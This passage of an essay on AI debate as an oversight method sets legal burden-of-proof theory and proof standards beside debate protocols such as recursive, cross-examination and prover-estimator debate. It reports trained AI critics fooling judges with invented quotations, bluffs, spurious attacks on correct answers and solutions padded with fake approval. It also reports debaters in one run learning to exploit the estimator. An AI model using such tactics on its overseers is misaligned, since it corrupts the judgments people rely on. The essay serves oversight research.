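| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 88% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 78% | 52% |

They conclude that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, although they were instructed to check the solution themselves. Question difficulty must also explain part of the drop, because critics tend to be wrong on difficult questions, where judges would do worse anyway.

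The middle row is surprising, because this is one of the pairings in which the judge almost always seemed to check the critic's claims. But that finding covers only debates the judge got right. The judge could have checked carefully in those and still copied the critic in the ones it got wrong. The weaker judges also made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they tried to check claims.

These figures are a warning about training with constant-sum reward, because a judge that never changes will keep following the critic as training makes the critic less reliable.

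### Judges who start out wrong

A judge may also start with a mistaken belief, which works like a private default because the judge will keep it unless persuaded otherwise. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical ones. They judged each claim again after either questioning two AI debaters over three rounds or talking to a single AI adviser, which argued for the truth half the time.

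| Judges | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Sceptics improved as much as other participants after a debate, but their advantage over sceptics who had a single adviser was not statistically significant. Sceptics and other participants also started out almost equally accurate, so being a sceptic is a poor guide to whether a participant was wrong about a particular claim.

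Among mainstream participants, debate's advantage over a single adviser came from those who had first answered correctly. Having an opponent present helped protect them from a misleading speaker, and only 13% abandoned the right answer after a debate, compared with 36% after talking to a single adviser. Debate was no better at correcting wrong answers, since about 43% of those who had first answered wrongly switched to the right answer after a debate and about 42% did after hearing from a single adviser.

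Debate changed the minds of 62% of participants who were wrong and unsure, but only 33% of those who were wrong and at least 70% confident. If a critic raises doubts that support what a judge already firmly believes, an honest proposer can expect to lose most of the time.

These debaters were copies of GPT-4o that argued for assigned sides and had not been trained to win. Rahman and colleagues found that the debaters most often tried to persuade people by presenting conflicting evidence, which they did for 67% of claims. Casting doubt on the other side is therefore normal in a debate and doesn't identify the dishonest debater. Single advisers urged participants to think critically for 20–23% of claims when arguing for something false, and for about 15% when arguing for something true.

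### What is left when the style is controlled

Much of the worst conduct in these experiments was stylistic, and developers can partly control style. Word limits made the biggest difference. In Kenton and colleagues' first runs, without limits, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. At 150 words, critics still used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy held steady.

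Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably teach debaters to fool the judge unless something restricts them. They also regret that the restriction they chose, a 100-word limit, may keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

The judge also had instructions to ignore persuasive language. Kenton and colleagues report no run without this instruction, so its effect is unknown, but it was clearly not enough by itself. Despite this instruction, the weakened judge accepted the critic's bluffs, and the standard judge accepted solutions padded with fake approval.

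Controlling the proposer's style can lower accuracy. In a version without a critic, Kenton and colleagues made the proposer write its solution in short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. They suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

None of these measures removes a doubt's content. Suppose an editor rewrote the critics' objections in neutral language before the judge saw them:

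| Objection | What the editor would remove | What would be left | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution is incomplete | Harsh, emotional wording | Some steps lack a full proof | A rule on how much proof is enough |
| An invented quotation | Bold type and capitals | The invented quotation | Reading the solution |
| The question might mean complex numbers | Almost nothing | The ambiguity | Settling what the question means |
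| "Examine the derivative" | The tone of suspicion | A request to check one step | Checking that step |
| The search method could fail on a harder case | Almost nothing | The doubt | Finding such a case, or proving there is none |

None of the five studies rewrote critiques in a plain style and asked the judge again. The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest, but it made speeches more manipulative instead of plainer. It shows that style can sway a judge, but not how much of a trained critic's success would remain if its critiques were written plainly.

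Most of the objections in the table had answers. An opponent could have exposed an invented quotation in one sentence, and the judge could have checked the derivative in one line. These are spurious critiques. The invented quotations worked on a weak judge when the proposer had no chance to reply, while the request to examine the derivative failed once the proposer answered it. The complaint that a solution is incomplete comes closest to an unanswerable doubt, because the proposer can't satisfy it until the rules define a complete solution. No trained critic in these studies is known to have built an obfuscated argument, which would be hard to fit into 150 words.

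### Reward for rejection, or reward for doubt?

These critics could get a correct answer rejected either by convincing the judge that it was wrong or by leaving the judge unsure. Only the second depends on the default verdict. None of the experiments separates the two effects, because none changed the default alone.

The comparisons they do make all change something else. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, they changed how well it could check an argument, and perhaps also what it did when unsure. Giving the critic two different sets of instructions changed neither the judge nor the reward. Swapping one judge for another, as in the MATH experiment, changes both the judge's ability and its biases. Even the complaints about incomplete solutions could have worked either by convincing the judge that a solution was wrong or by convincing it that nobody had shown the solution to be right.

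Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary runs (covered in a later section), but they reported only how well those runs performed, not what the critics argued.

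## Burden-of-proof rules and the errors they trade

"Hold unless shown safe" and "release unless a fault is shown" are burden-of-proof rules, and a developer can choose between them. But lawyers use "burden of proof" for several things, and a developer can change one without changing the others.

| Term | What it decides | In the payment debate |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of producing evidence | How much a side must present to avoid losing automatically | A proposer with no test results loses before any debate |
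| Burden of persuasion | Which side loses if the judge remains unconvinced | The proposer, under "hold unless shown safe" |
| Standard of proof | How confident the judge must be before the side with the burden wins | 0.8 |

Even specialists use these terms loosely. *Shifting the Burden of Evidence*, a study of tribunals that hear disputes between foreign investors and governments, gives "burden of production" and "burden of persuasion" as names for the same thing. A company that confuses the two and is tired of vague objections might lower its standard of proof, and so release more unsafe software, when it only needed to make critics produce some evidence.

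In *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828), the English logician Richard Whately explained that a presumption lets one side hold its position until someone gives a good enough reason against it. It does not mean that the position is probably true. He warned that a debater who forgets to claim this advantage is like a garrison that leaves a defensible fortress to fight in the open. The tobacco companies kept the advantage by never trying to prove that smoking was safe.

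In *Burden of Proof*, Walton relates the burden to three traditional fallacies: attacking the person, assuming what you have to prove, and arguing from ignorance. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) quotes Richard Gaskins's summary of the argument from ignorance as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". An AI critic's version would be "you are wrong, because you cannot prove that you are right". Under "hold unless shown safe", the critic can win this way without committing a fallacy, because the verdict depends only on whether the proposer has proved its case. It would be a fallacy to conclude from the lack of proof that the change is unsafe.

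### How a burden moves during a debate

Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, who build formal models of legal argument, add a "tactical" burden, which at any moment lies on the side that would lose if the argument stopped there. The law assigns the burden of persuasion on each issue and leaves it in place, but the tactical burden can change hands with every speech. In the payment debate, with a standard of 0.8, it might move like this:

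| Latest step | Judge's credence that the change is safe | Verdict if the debate stopped | Who now has to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | Hold | Proposer |
| Proposer cites the lock and the tests (4 to 1 in favour) | 0.90 | Release | Critic |
| Critic says the lock might expire early (3 to 1 against) | 0.76 | Hold | Proposer |
| Proposer produces logs of the lock's timing (2 to 1 in favour) | 0.86 | Release | Critic |

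The proposer carries the burden of persuasion throughout. If the rules give the critic the last turn, the proposer has a tactical burden and no chance to meet it, which is one reason the last word is valuable.

Criminal law also shows how to split the burdens. In many common-law countries, a defendant who pleads self-defence has to produce some evidence of it. The prosecution must then prove that the killing was not in self-defence. A debate protocol could treat doubts the same way. The critic would have to produce some evidence that the lock expires early before the proposer had to answer, but the proposer would still have to persuade the judge that the change was safe.

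### How confident should the judge be?

Suppose accepting an unsafe change costs the company *A*, and rejecting a safe one costs it *R*. If the judge's credence that the change is safe is *p*, accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A* and rejecting has an expected cost of *pR*. Accepting is at least as good when

(1 − *p*)*A* ≤ *pR*, or *p* ≥ *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If a lost payment does nine times as much harm as a delayed release, *A* is 9, *R* is 1 and the threshold is 0.9. At a credence of 0.85, the expected harm is 1.35 from releasing the change and 0.85 from holding it. The payment company's threshold of 0.8 implies that the company considers an unsafe release four times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

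A standard of proof should depend only on the ratio of the harms from the two possible mistakes. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that multiplying both harms by the same number changes nothing, although people often defend strict standards by saying that the stakes are high. High stakes justify a strict standard only if one mistake is worse than the other.

A claim with several parts can fail a test of "more likely than not" even when each part is probably true. Suppose the payment change is safe only if the lock works and the database recovers from crashes, and the judge gives each an independent 70% chance. The chance of both is 49%, so the proposer fails the test. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, avoids this by reading the standard as a ratio between competing accounts. The proposer would then win, because 49% is higher than the 21% chance that only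 the lock fails, the 21% chance that only the database fails and the 9% chance that both do.

This has the appeal of making a critic commit to a particular account of what went wrong, but a company that released the change would still face a 51% chance of some failure. The company needs the total probability of failure to make a decision about software, although a ratio may be a reasonable way to choose between two witnesses' stories.

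### What a threshold does to the debaters

The cost formula takes the cases before the judge as given. Kaplow's main objection is that people know the legal standard before they act. If courts require less evidence, they deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage, or "chill", useful ones, as when doctors avoid risky patients for fear of being sued. The best standard therefore depends on how many acts of each kind it would prevent and how much those acts matter. Kaplow finds that these factors have almost nothing to do with whether a particular defendant is probably guilty.

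A stricter standard of proof can even lead to more wrongful findings of liability. If it weakens deterrence, people commit more harmful acts, the authorities pursue more cases, and more innocent people come under investigation.

Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct differently. When a regulator decides whether to permit a merger or a drug, the main question is what will happen next, and the calculation is close to the cost formula. A verdict in AI debate controls future conduct if it determines whether software is released. If it only determines reward in training, it works more like a legal penalty, because its purpose is to change how the debaters behave.

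These two jobs can require different thresholds. Suppose a proposer can work carefully, which always produces a safe change, or carelessly, which never does. After the debate, the evidence for the change looks strong, fair, poor or bad:

| Evidence | If the proposer was careful | If the proposer was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 2% |
| Fair | 30% | 18% |
| Poor | 20% | 30% |
| Bad | 10% | 50% |

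A judge who starts with a credence of 0.7 and requires 0.9 will accept only strong evidence, because fair evidence raises the credence to just 0.80. Careful work then wins 40% of the time and careless work 2%, so careful work earns 0.38 more reward on average. If the judge also accepted fair evidence, careful work would win 70% of the time and careless work 20%, a difference of 0.50. Accepting poor evidence too would reduce the difference to 0.40.

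Now suppose that working carefully lowers the proposer's reward by 0.45, perhaps because the developer penalises long reasoning. Under the strict rule, the proposer learns to be careless, and the judge accepts about two of every 100 changes, both unsafe. If the judge also accepts fair evidence, the proposer learns to be careful, and the judge accepts about 70 of every 100, all safe. The numbers are invented, and if care did not lower the reward, training would favour it under all three rules. But they show how a threshold that suits decisions about what to release can be a bad choice for setting rewards.

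*Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) proves a general version of this for negligence cases. To encourage care as much as possible, a court should find against the defendant when the evidence is more probable if the defendant was careless than if they were careful. It should ignore the defendant's reputation and how common carelessness is among similar people. In the example, this means accepting strong and fair evidence. A developer could follow the same rule when assigning rewards, while still using the proposer's track record and a threshold of 0.9 when deciding what to release.

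The result assumes that the only choice is how careful to be. Kaplow also derives it in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, but argues that the answer changes once a rule can discourage useful activity. An AI proposer that chooses its own projects might learn to suggest only trivial changes that no critic could attack. A proposer given a set maths problem has to answer, but it may learn to avoid sound methods that the judge distrusts.

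A stricter standard for acceptance makes it easier for a critic to win by confusing the debate, so the critic has less reason to look for a real fault.

### Who should lose when the deciding fact stays hidden?

Whatever the threshold, the judge has to interpret silence. If nobody mentions how the payment software behaved under heavy traffic, perhaps nobody knows, or perhaps one side is hiding the result.

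*The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) models an arbitrator who must decide how much one party owes another and tries to get as close as possible to the true amount. For various possible amounts, each party may or may not learn whether the true amount is higher or lower. The parties submit evidence at the same time, and they can hide what they know but cannot forge evidence. In the equilibrium Shin describes, each party reveals only evidence that helps its own case.

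Because the judge doesn't know what each party knows, it can't assume that a silent party is hiding the worst, but it can consider how well informed each party is likely to be. In a simplified case with one fact, suppose the software is equally likely to pass or fail under heavy traffic, and the proposer has an 80% chance of knowing the result and the critic 60%. If the software passes, the judge hears nothing only when the proposer doesn't know, which is 20% of the time. If it fails, the judge hears nothing only when the critic doesn't know, which is 40% of the time. Silence is twice as likely if the software fails, so the judge should lower its credence that the software passes from 50% to 33%.

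The better-informed side should therefore usually lose when nobody produces the fact. If the critic were better informed, the fact's absence would favour the proposer. If both sides were equally likely to know the fact, its absence would favour neither.

Demougin and Fluet reach a similar conclusion when there is already some evidence. In one of their examples, this evidence slightly favours the defendant, because it is only 0.9 times as probable if the defendant was careless as if the defendant was careful. The court should use that ratio if both sides are equally likely to have the remaining evidence. If the defendant has an 80% chance of having it and the plaintiff 60%, the ratio rises to about 1.2 when nobody produces it, so the defendant should lose.

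In self-play, the debaters are copies of one model and both read the same solution, so they know roughly the same things. The judge can then infer little from a debater's silence, and the verdict should depend on the visible evidence and the standard of proof. The judge knows less than either debater, but that matters less here because the inference depends on how much the debaters know compared with each other. The burden should move to the proposer if only the proposer could run tests, and towards the critic if the critic could easily have run a test that would have proved its point.

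In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compares an arbitrator who hears both parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties is better, even if the investigator is on average as well informed as they are, because a well-placed burden of proof lets the arbitrator learn from "apparently inconclusive contests". A judge who knows less than the debaters should gain even more from hearing them. An inconclusive debate can therefore still be informative, provided the judge knows who could have settled it.

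But everyone also needs to know how the judge will interpret silence. Demougin and Fluet describe a patient who has limited evidence of a doctor's negligence. If courts find for the patient unless the doctor replies, a careful doctor will produce good records, so a doctor's silence is suspicious. If courts find the patient's evidence insufficient, even a careful doctor has no reason to reply, so silence means little. Either way, doctors respond in a way that justifies the courts' practice. A written burden-of-proof rule can steer everyone to the better practice, and so can a judge who announces during the case how they will rule if nobody adds anything. An AI judge could make the same announcement between rounds.

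All of these models assume that parties can conceal evidence but not invent it. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, critics broke that assumption by making up quotations for the weakened judge, so the models apply only to evidence that the judge can verify.

### Which replies should count?

A proposer accused of a faulty lock might reply that the database is excellent. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies how a judge should treat replies like this, which don't address the accusation, when both debaters know everything relevant and the judge knows none of it.

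In their model, five equally important facts each favour one debater, and the debater with at least three should win. The debaters can't lie, but the judge has time to hear only two facts. There are 32 possible ways for the five facts to fall. Glazer and Rubinstein count how many lead to the wrong verdict under the best rules for each format:

| Format | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two facts | 4 |
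| Both debaters present one fact at the same time | 5 |
| One debater presents a fact and the other replies | 3 |

When two debaters speak simultaneously, some verdicts depend on chance, so five is an expected number.

The judge can limit the errors to three only by accepting some true replies and rejecting others. Under one such rule, fact 2 is the only acceptable reply to fact 1, and fact 4 is the only acceptable reply to fact 3. Facts 1 and 3 therefore do not answer each other, although the facts are equally important and independent. The judge learns something when a debater fails to give the required reply, because the debater would have given it if it were true.

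People seem to reason this way already. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent has shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the student can cite improvement in one of four other cities. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and at most 21% chose any one of the others. A debater who cites a different city seems to admit that education got worse in Manila too.

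For AI debate, this supports requiring a proposer to answer the doubt about the lock before praising the database. But the best rule in the model is an arbitrary list of which fact answers which. When Glazer and Rubinstein allowed only rules that can be stated simply, such as "answer a Far Eastern city with a Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region", the number of errors rose to seven, more than when one debater speaks alone. So "stay on the topic" may be a poor rule even if it sounds like good advice to a judge.

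A different kind of rule eliminates the errors. One debater lists three facts as favourable, and the other, the critic, wins only by showing that one of them is not. The critic can't refute a true list, and if any item is false, the critic knows which one to attack. The judge has to check only that fact. This rule puts the burden of proof on the critic, and it works because the critic knows everything. If the critic had only an 80% chance of recognising a false item, the judge would accept a list with one false item 20% of the time. If the argument were obfuscated so that neither debater could find the flaw, the judge would accept almost every false list.

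### Reversing the burden for new drugs

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing a regulator that it was safe. After a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety first. But an application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected, so the default still favoured the company.

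In 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She had not shown that the drug was dangerous, but she found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which stopped the application from taking effect. While the company was still trying to satisfy her, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

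Supporters of the precautionary principle want similar rules for other possible hazards. A group of scientists and activists stated a strong form of the principle at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Keeping a drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but may leave others to die of the disease it treats. A principle that forbids every risky option would forbid both approving the drug and withholding it.

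The cost formula makes this objection somewhat more concrete. If wrongly withholding a drug for a fatal disease would be four times as bad as wrongly approving it, the regulator should approve the drug once its credence that approval is right reaches 0.2. For a mild sedative with the ratio reversed, the threshold would be 0.8. Kaplow observes that drug regulators don't simply ask whether a drug is more likely than not to be beneficial. They may approve one that helps fewer than half of patients if the benefits are dramatic and the side effects are mild.

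Reversing the burden also changes who has a reason to manufacture doubt. A company applying to sell a new drug now loses if questions about the drug's safety stay unresolved, so it has a reason to answer them or to hide bad results. But a company that already sells a drug can gain from doubts about a cheaper copy. Makers of brand-name drugs have filed petitions asking the FDA to require more evidence from makers of generic versions, and the FDA has denied most of the petitions. In 2007, Congress barred the agency from delaying approval of a generic because of such a petition unless the delay was necessary to protect public health. Some of the petitions may have been sincere, but the companies that filed them could profit from delay either way.

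Reversing the default in an AI debate would stop rewarding critics for unresolved doubts and start rewarding proposers for work that nobody can check. The harm caused by each default's errors is a better reason to choose between them than annoyance with the side that exploits the current one.

### Which honest arguments would tighter rules defeat?

A developer can restrict what debaters say or how the judge treats it, instead of reversing the default, but such a rule will sometimes cause an honest argument to lose.

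Kenton and colleagues gave their judge a rule against citing advanced results without proof. The rule exempted standard facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree, and the judge decided what counted as standard.

This rule would defeat a correct answer that depends on a theorem with a long proof. Suppose the problem is to find two consecutive whole numbers that are both powers of smaller whole numbers, such as squares or cubes, and to show that no other pair exists. The answer is 8 and 9. Preda Mihăilescu proved in 2002 that there are no others, but his proof is advanced and far too long to reproduce in an answer, so a proposer who cites it correctly would lose.

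The rule also lets critics raise doubts about whether a result is standard. Students in mathematics competitions often use the lifting-the-exponent lemma, but many university courses never cover it, so a critic could say it isn't standard without finding any error in the solution. The proposer's instructions didn't mention the rule, so the proposer could learn which results counted as standard only from the verdicts.

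Nobody in these experiments could look anything up. A judge with access to a library could replace this rule with a much narrower one requiring that the cited theorem exist and apply. The proposer would then have to produce a reference, which is easy if the theorem is real.

One rule would require the critic to name a specific error that changes the answer. The "Honest Broker" instructions already asked the critic for a "single, outcome-changing error", but training overrode them. The rule would have an effect only if the judge had to ignore any critique that didn't name such an error, which would place a burden of production on critics.

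A rule that requires the critic to identify a faulty step would defeat a critic who knows that an answer is wrong but can't say where. A critic might solve the problem by another method, get a different number and check it twice. This is good evidence against the proposer's answer, but it doesn't identify a faulty step. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, would have failed the same test in 1960, because her complaint was that the evidence for thalidomide was inadequate.

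The word "single" also excludes honest arguments that combine several doubts. Suppose the payment change depends on three untested components, each with an independent 8% chance of failing. Any one of these doubts alone would leave the judge 92% confident in the change, but all three together lower that confidence to 78%, below the company's threshold of 80%. A critic who may mention only one of them can't show that the change falls below the threshold.

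A critic who must name a specific error may invent one when the answer is correct. This is still an improvement if the judge can check the claim or the proposer can reply, because a false claim about line 40 is easier to expose than a general worry. If neither is possible, the requirement might just make the critic's lies more convincing.

After their critics learned to attack correct solutions, the researchers who ran the MATH experiment suggested a large penalty whenever the proposer could identify a critique as spurious. They did not test this, and were unsure whether such patches would make the protocol robust or just lead to subtler failures.

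The penalty would defeat true objections that are hard to explain. Suppose a critic who concedes gets 0, one who wins gets 1, and one whose objection the judge considers spurious pays a penalty:

| Objection | Chance of winning | Chance the judge calls it spurious | Expected reward with a penalty of 0.4 | Expected reward with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and easy to check | 60% | 10% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
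| True but subtle | 20% | 40% | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| False | 20% | 60% | −0.04 | −0.40 |

With these illustrative figures, a penalty between about 0.33 and 0.5 discourages false objections but leaves subtle true ones worth making. A larger penalty discourages those too, which is Kaplow's chilling effect applied to critics. A judge who was better at recognising subtle errors would widen the range but would have less need of the penalty.

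The proposer also has an incentive to call every critique spurious, so the rules would need a burden of proof for that accusation too. They could reasonably require the proposer to quote the critic's false statement and show why it is false. This would work well against invented quotations. It would work less well against the complaint that a solution was not a complete proof, which critics also made in the MATH experiment, unless the rules specified how complete a solution had to be.

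The same researchers also suggested having both debaters write their final statements at the same time, so that neither gets the last word. This would stop a critic from praising a solution and then attacking it when the proposer can no longer respond. But it would prevent an honest proposer from answering a new objection, and an honest critic from exposing a new lie. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, simultaneous speeches produce more errors than a speech and a reply, because neither debater can respond to the other. The model has only one round, so simultaneous final statements might add fewer errors in a debate where both sides had already exchanged several arguments.

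## Protocols in which a doubt must name its target

A rule that makes the critic name a specific error penalises an honest critic who can tell that an answer is wrong but not why. In recursive debate, the format of the later physics debates, the critic only has to attack one of the proposer's sub-claims, or the step from them to the conclusion, and the next round deals with that point alone. Saying only that the payment change might be unsafe doesn't count as an attack. The critic has to say whether it doubts the lock, the tests, or that the two together would make the change safe.

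### Questioning an earlier copy

Under the rules Barnes and colleagues tried in 2019, each debater could attach objections to the other's claims. The opponent either conceded an objection, which then became part of the opponent's argument, or challenged it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

In their simplest example, one debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to whether there are five primes up to 10 or four, and then to whether two of them lie "between 5 and 10" or only one. The judge can't settle that because "between" is ambiguous. If it includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, only 7 is left. A debater who never specifies the meaning can switch between the two meanings, as in the iceberg debate.

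Cross-examination is meant to stop this. The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved at the moment it made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. The opponent can ask the question about ten times and show the judge any one of the answers. If the answers agree, they identify the part to attack, and if they don't, the opponent can show the judge the inconsistency. In the payment debate, the proposer could take a copy of the critic saved before it had any information about which meaning would help it, and ask what it meant by payments that "go missing".

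Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples. In theory, it also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are too long to write out, though only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. But they suspected that the game has no stable best strategy, because a debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies, and in self-play the opponent is also a copy. They also worried that cross-examination might give a dishonest debater new ways to create confusion and force a draw. And because it exposes only inconsistency, it doesn't catch a critic who answers every time that some step must be wrong but that it doesn't know which.

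The rules also don't make every objection honest, since an objection can name its target and still be false. Barnes and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection that has a better than 10% chance of succeeding.

### Paying to continue

A debater who can choose where the debate goes next can keep returning to the same question. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano later added a rule that both debaters say at the end of each round whether they will give up a little of their score to continue. If only one is willing, it chooses the next sub-claim. If both are willing, one of them is picked at random to choose, and if neither is, the debate ends.

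Suppose each choice carries a penalty of 0.02. A proposer who needs three more rounds to reach a line of code that the judge can read takes a total penalty of 0.06, but wins a debate it would otherwise have lost. A critic who keeps asking the same question is penalized every time and never reaches anything the judge can confirm.

Which side bears the charge depends on the default, though. Under "hold unless shown safe", the critic wins if the debate stops early, so it can raise a doubt and then decline the charge for further rounds. The proposer has to take on the charge for every round needed to answer the doubt. If an answer took 50 rounds, the total charge would equal the reward for winning. The charge discourages stalling by the side that needs the debate to continue, but it doesn't deter a critic that wins if the debate stops.

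### A probability for every sub-claim

All of these devices work best when an honest debater knows which sub-claim to attack, but in an obfuscated argument neither debater knows. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by giving up recursion. The proposer has to write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge. For the payment change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

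Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, brings recursion back by changing the critic's job. The critic, now called the estimator, makes no accusations. It gives probabilities, and the proposer (the "prover") tries to show that they are wrong:

1. The proposer says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. A random draw with that probability comes out "true" or "false", and the proposer earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
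2. The proposer says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A second draw, from these new probabilities, makes each sub-claim "true" or "false", and a fixed rule works out what that implies for the claim above. On average, this measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old one. The proposer gains the difference if it named the right direction and loses it if it named the wrong one.
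5. The proposer picks a sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. At the bottom, the judge rules on the last sub-claim, and the proposer gains or loses the gap between this ruling and the estimator's probability.

The proposer and the estimator play a zero-sum game whose stakes rise with each round. In the last step, a copy of the proposer that hasn't seen the debate gives the judge the evidence. Much like cross-examination, this stops the proposer from tailoring the evidence to the dispute.

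A small example shows what this does to an unfounded doubt. Suppose the payment change is safe because two things are both true: the lock lasts long enough, and nothing else writes to the account. The stakes are 0.25 for the opening draw, 0.5 for the comparison in step 4, and 1 for the judge's ruling. The table gives the proposer's average reward for three estimators:

| What the estimator does | Opening draw | Comparison | Judge's ruling | Total |
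|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the change is certainly safe, and so are both sub-claims | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 20%, then admits that both sub-claims are certain | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | **0.45** |
| Says 20%, then gives each sub-claim 60% and the two together 20% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | **0.45** |

By doubting the change, the estimator avoids losing 0.20 at the start but loses 0.40 later. It loses by the same amount whether it gives up the doubt when it reaches the sub-claims or carries it down to a sub-claim that the judge can check.

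The protocol also handles the obfuscated argument with 1,024 leaves, one of them false. The estimator says that the main claim is false and gives each half of the argument a 50% chance of being true, each quarter a 75% chance, and each leaf a 1,023 in 1,024 chance. The proposer can gain only by saying which of these figures is wrong and in which direction, and it can't do that because it doesn't know where the flaw is. If neither debater can find a flaw, the estimator wins, which reverses the default in the 2019 rules.

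### Why a true argument can still lose

An estimator could give the same figures for a sound argument with 1,024 leaves. Its probability for each leaf would be only 1/1,024 too low, so the proposer would collect about 0.001 when the judge confirmed a leaf. If the stakes rose by a factor of 1.5 each round, the estimator would have saved about 0.012 in the opening draw by denying the claim. That is twelve times what the proposer would collect, so the estimator would gain by spreading doubt thinly over many sub-claims.

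Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a reward to an honest proposer only if its argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong. *ρ* is 2 when the conclusion needs both of two sub-claims, and 100 when it needs all of 100. The stakes rise by a factor of *ρ* each round, which makes thinly spread doubt unprofitable but also shrinks the opening reward. For the argument with 1,024 leaves, split in two at each of ten levels, *ρ* is 2 and the opening reward is 1/2,048. Training might need a thousand or more debates to pick up a signal that small.

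The guarantee has two parts. If the proposer can answer every sub-claim and knows at least one stable way to break up the claim, it can earn an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) over *d* levels by being honest, however powerful the estimator is. For every dishonest proposer, there is an estimator that limits the proposer's average reward to roughly what its share of correct answers would earn. The second part doesn't depend on stability, so when an argument is unstable, the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones.

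The estimator needs more computing power than the proposer. The bound on how much more includes a factor that grows with the number of sub-claims in each round, from 64 for two sub-claims to about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. It builds one from the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so training has to find one another way. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so the judge may still get an individual question wrong.

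*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the only reported attempt to train language models on the protocol. Two copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters debated questions about passages several thousand words long, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that a game can have an honest equilibrium that training doesn't reach.

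That is a fair warning, but weak evidence against the protocol itself. The model was very small, and before training it sometimes failed to state a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on the larger models' verdicts about each sub-claim, instead of using the protocol's constant-sum reward. The theory assumes that the estimator responds almost perfectly to whatever the proposer does, but they updated the estimator only five times for each proposer update.

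### Call the argument fragile, or pick a sub-claim

Li, Xun and Chen found and fixed an error in prover-estimator debate's original definition of stability, then joined the researchers behind its current version. In 2026, they and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol that drops the probabilities. The proposer breaks its claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. The critic can then win immediately by showing that the argument is too sensitive, meaning that errors in too few of the sub-claims would overturn it. Otherwise, the critic has to pick a sub-claim to continue with. After a fixed number of levels, the judge decides the debate by ruling on a single sub-claim.

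Anyone can calculate the sensitivity, *ρ*. Each sub-claim gets a weight so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition, and it equals the number in the definition of stability.

Suppose the payment change counts as safe if the lock works and at least two of three test suites are sound, and the proposer claims that all four are fine. A faulty lock would overturn the conclusion by itself, so the lock needs a weight of 1. Two unsound test suites would also overturn it, so each suite needs only 0.5. The weights total 2.5, and the critic picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to them, choosing the lock 40% of the time and each test suite 20%. If the conclusion is false, either the lock is faulty or at least two suites are unsound, so the critic picks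 a false sub-claim at least 40% of the time.

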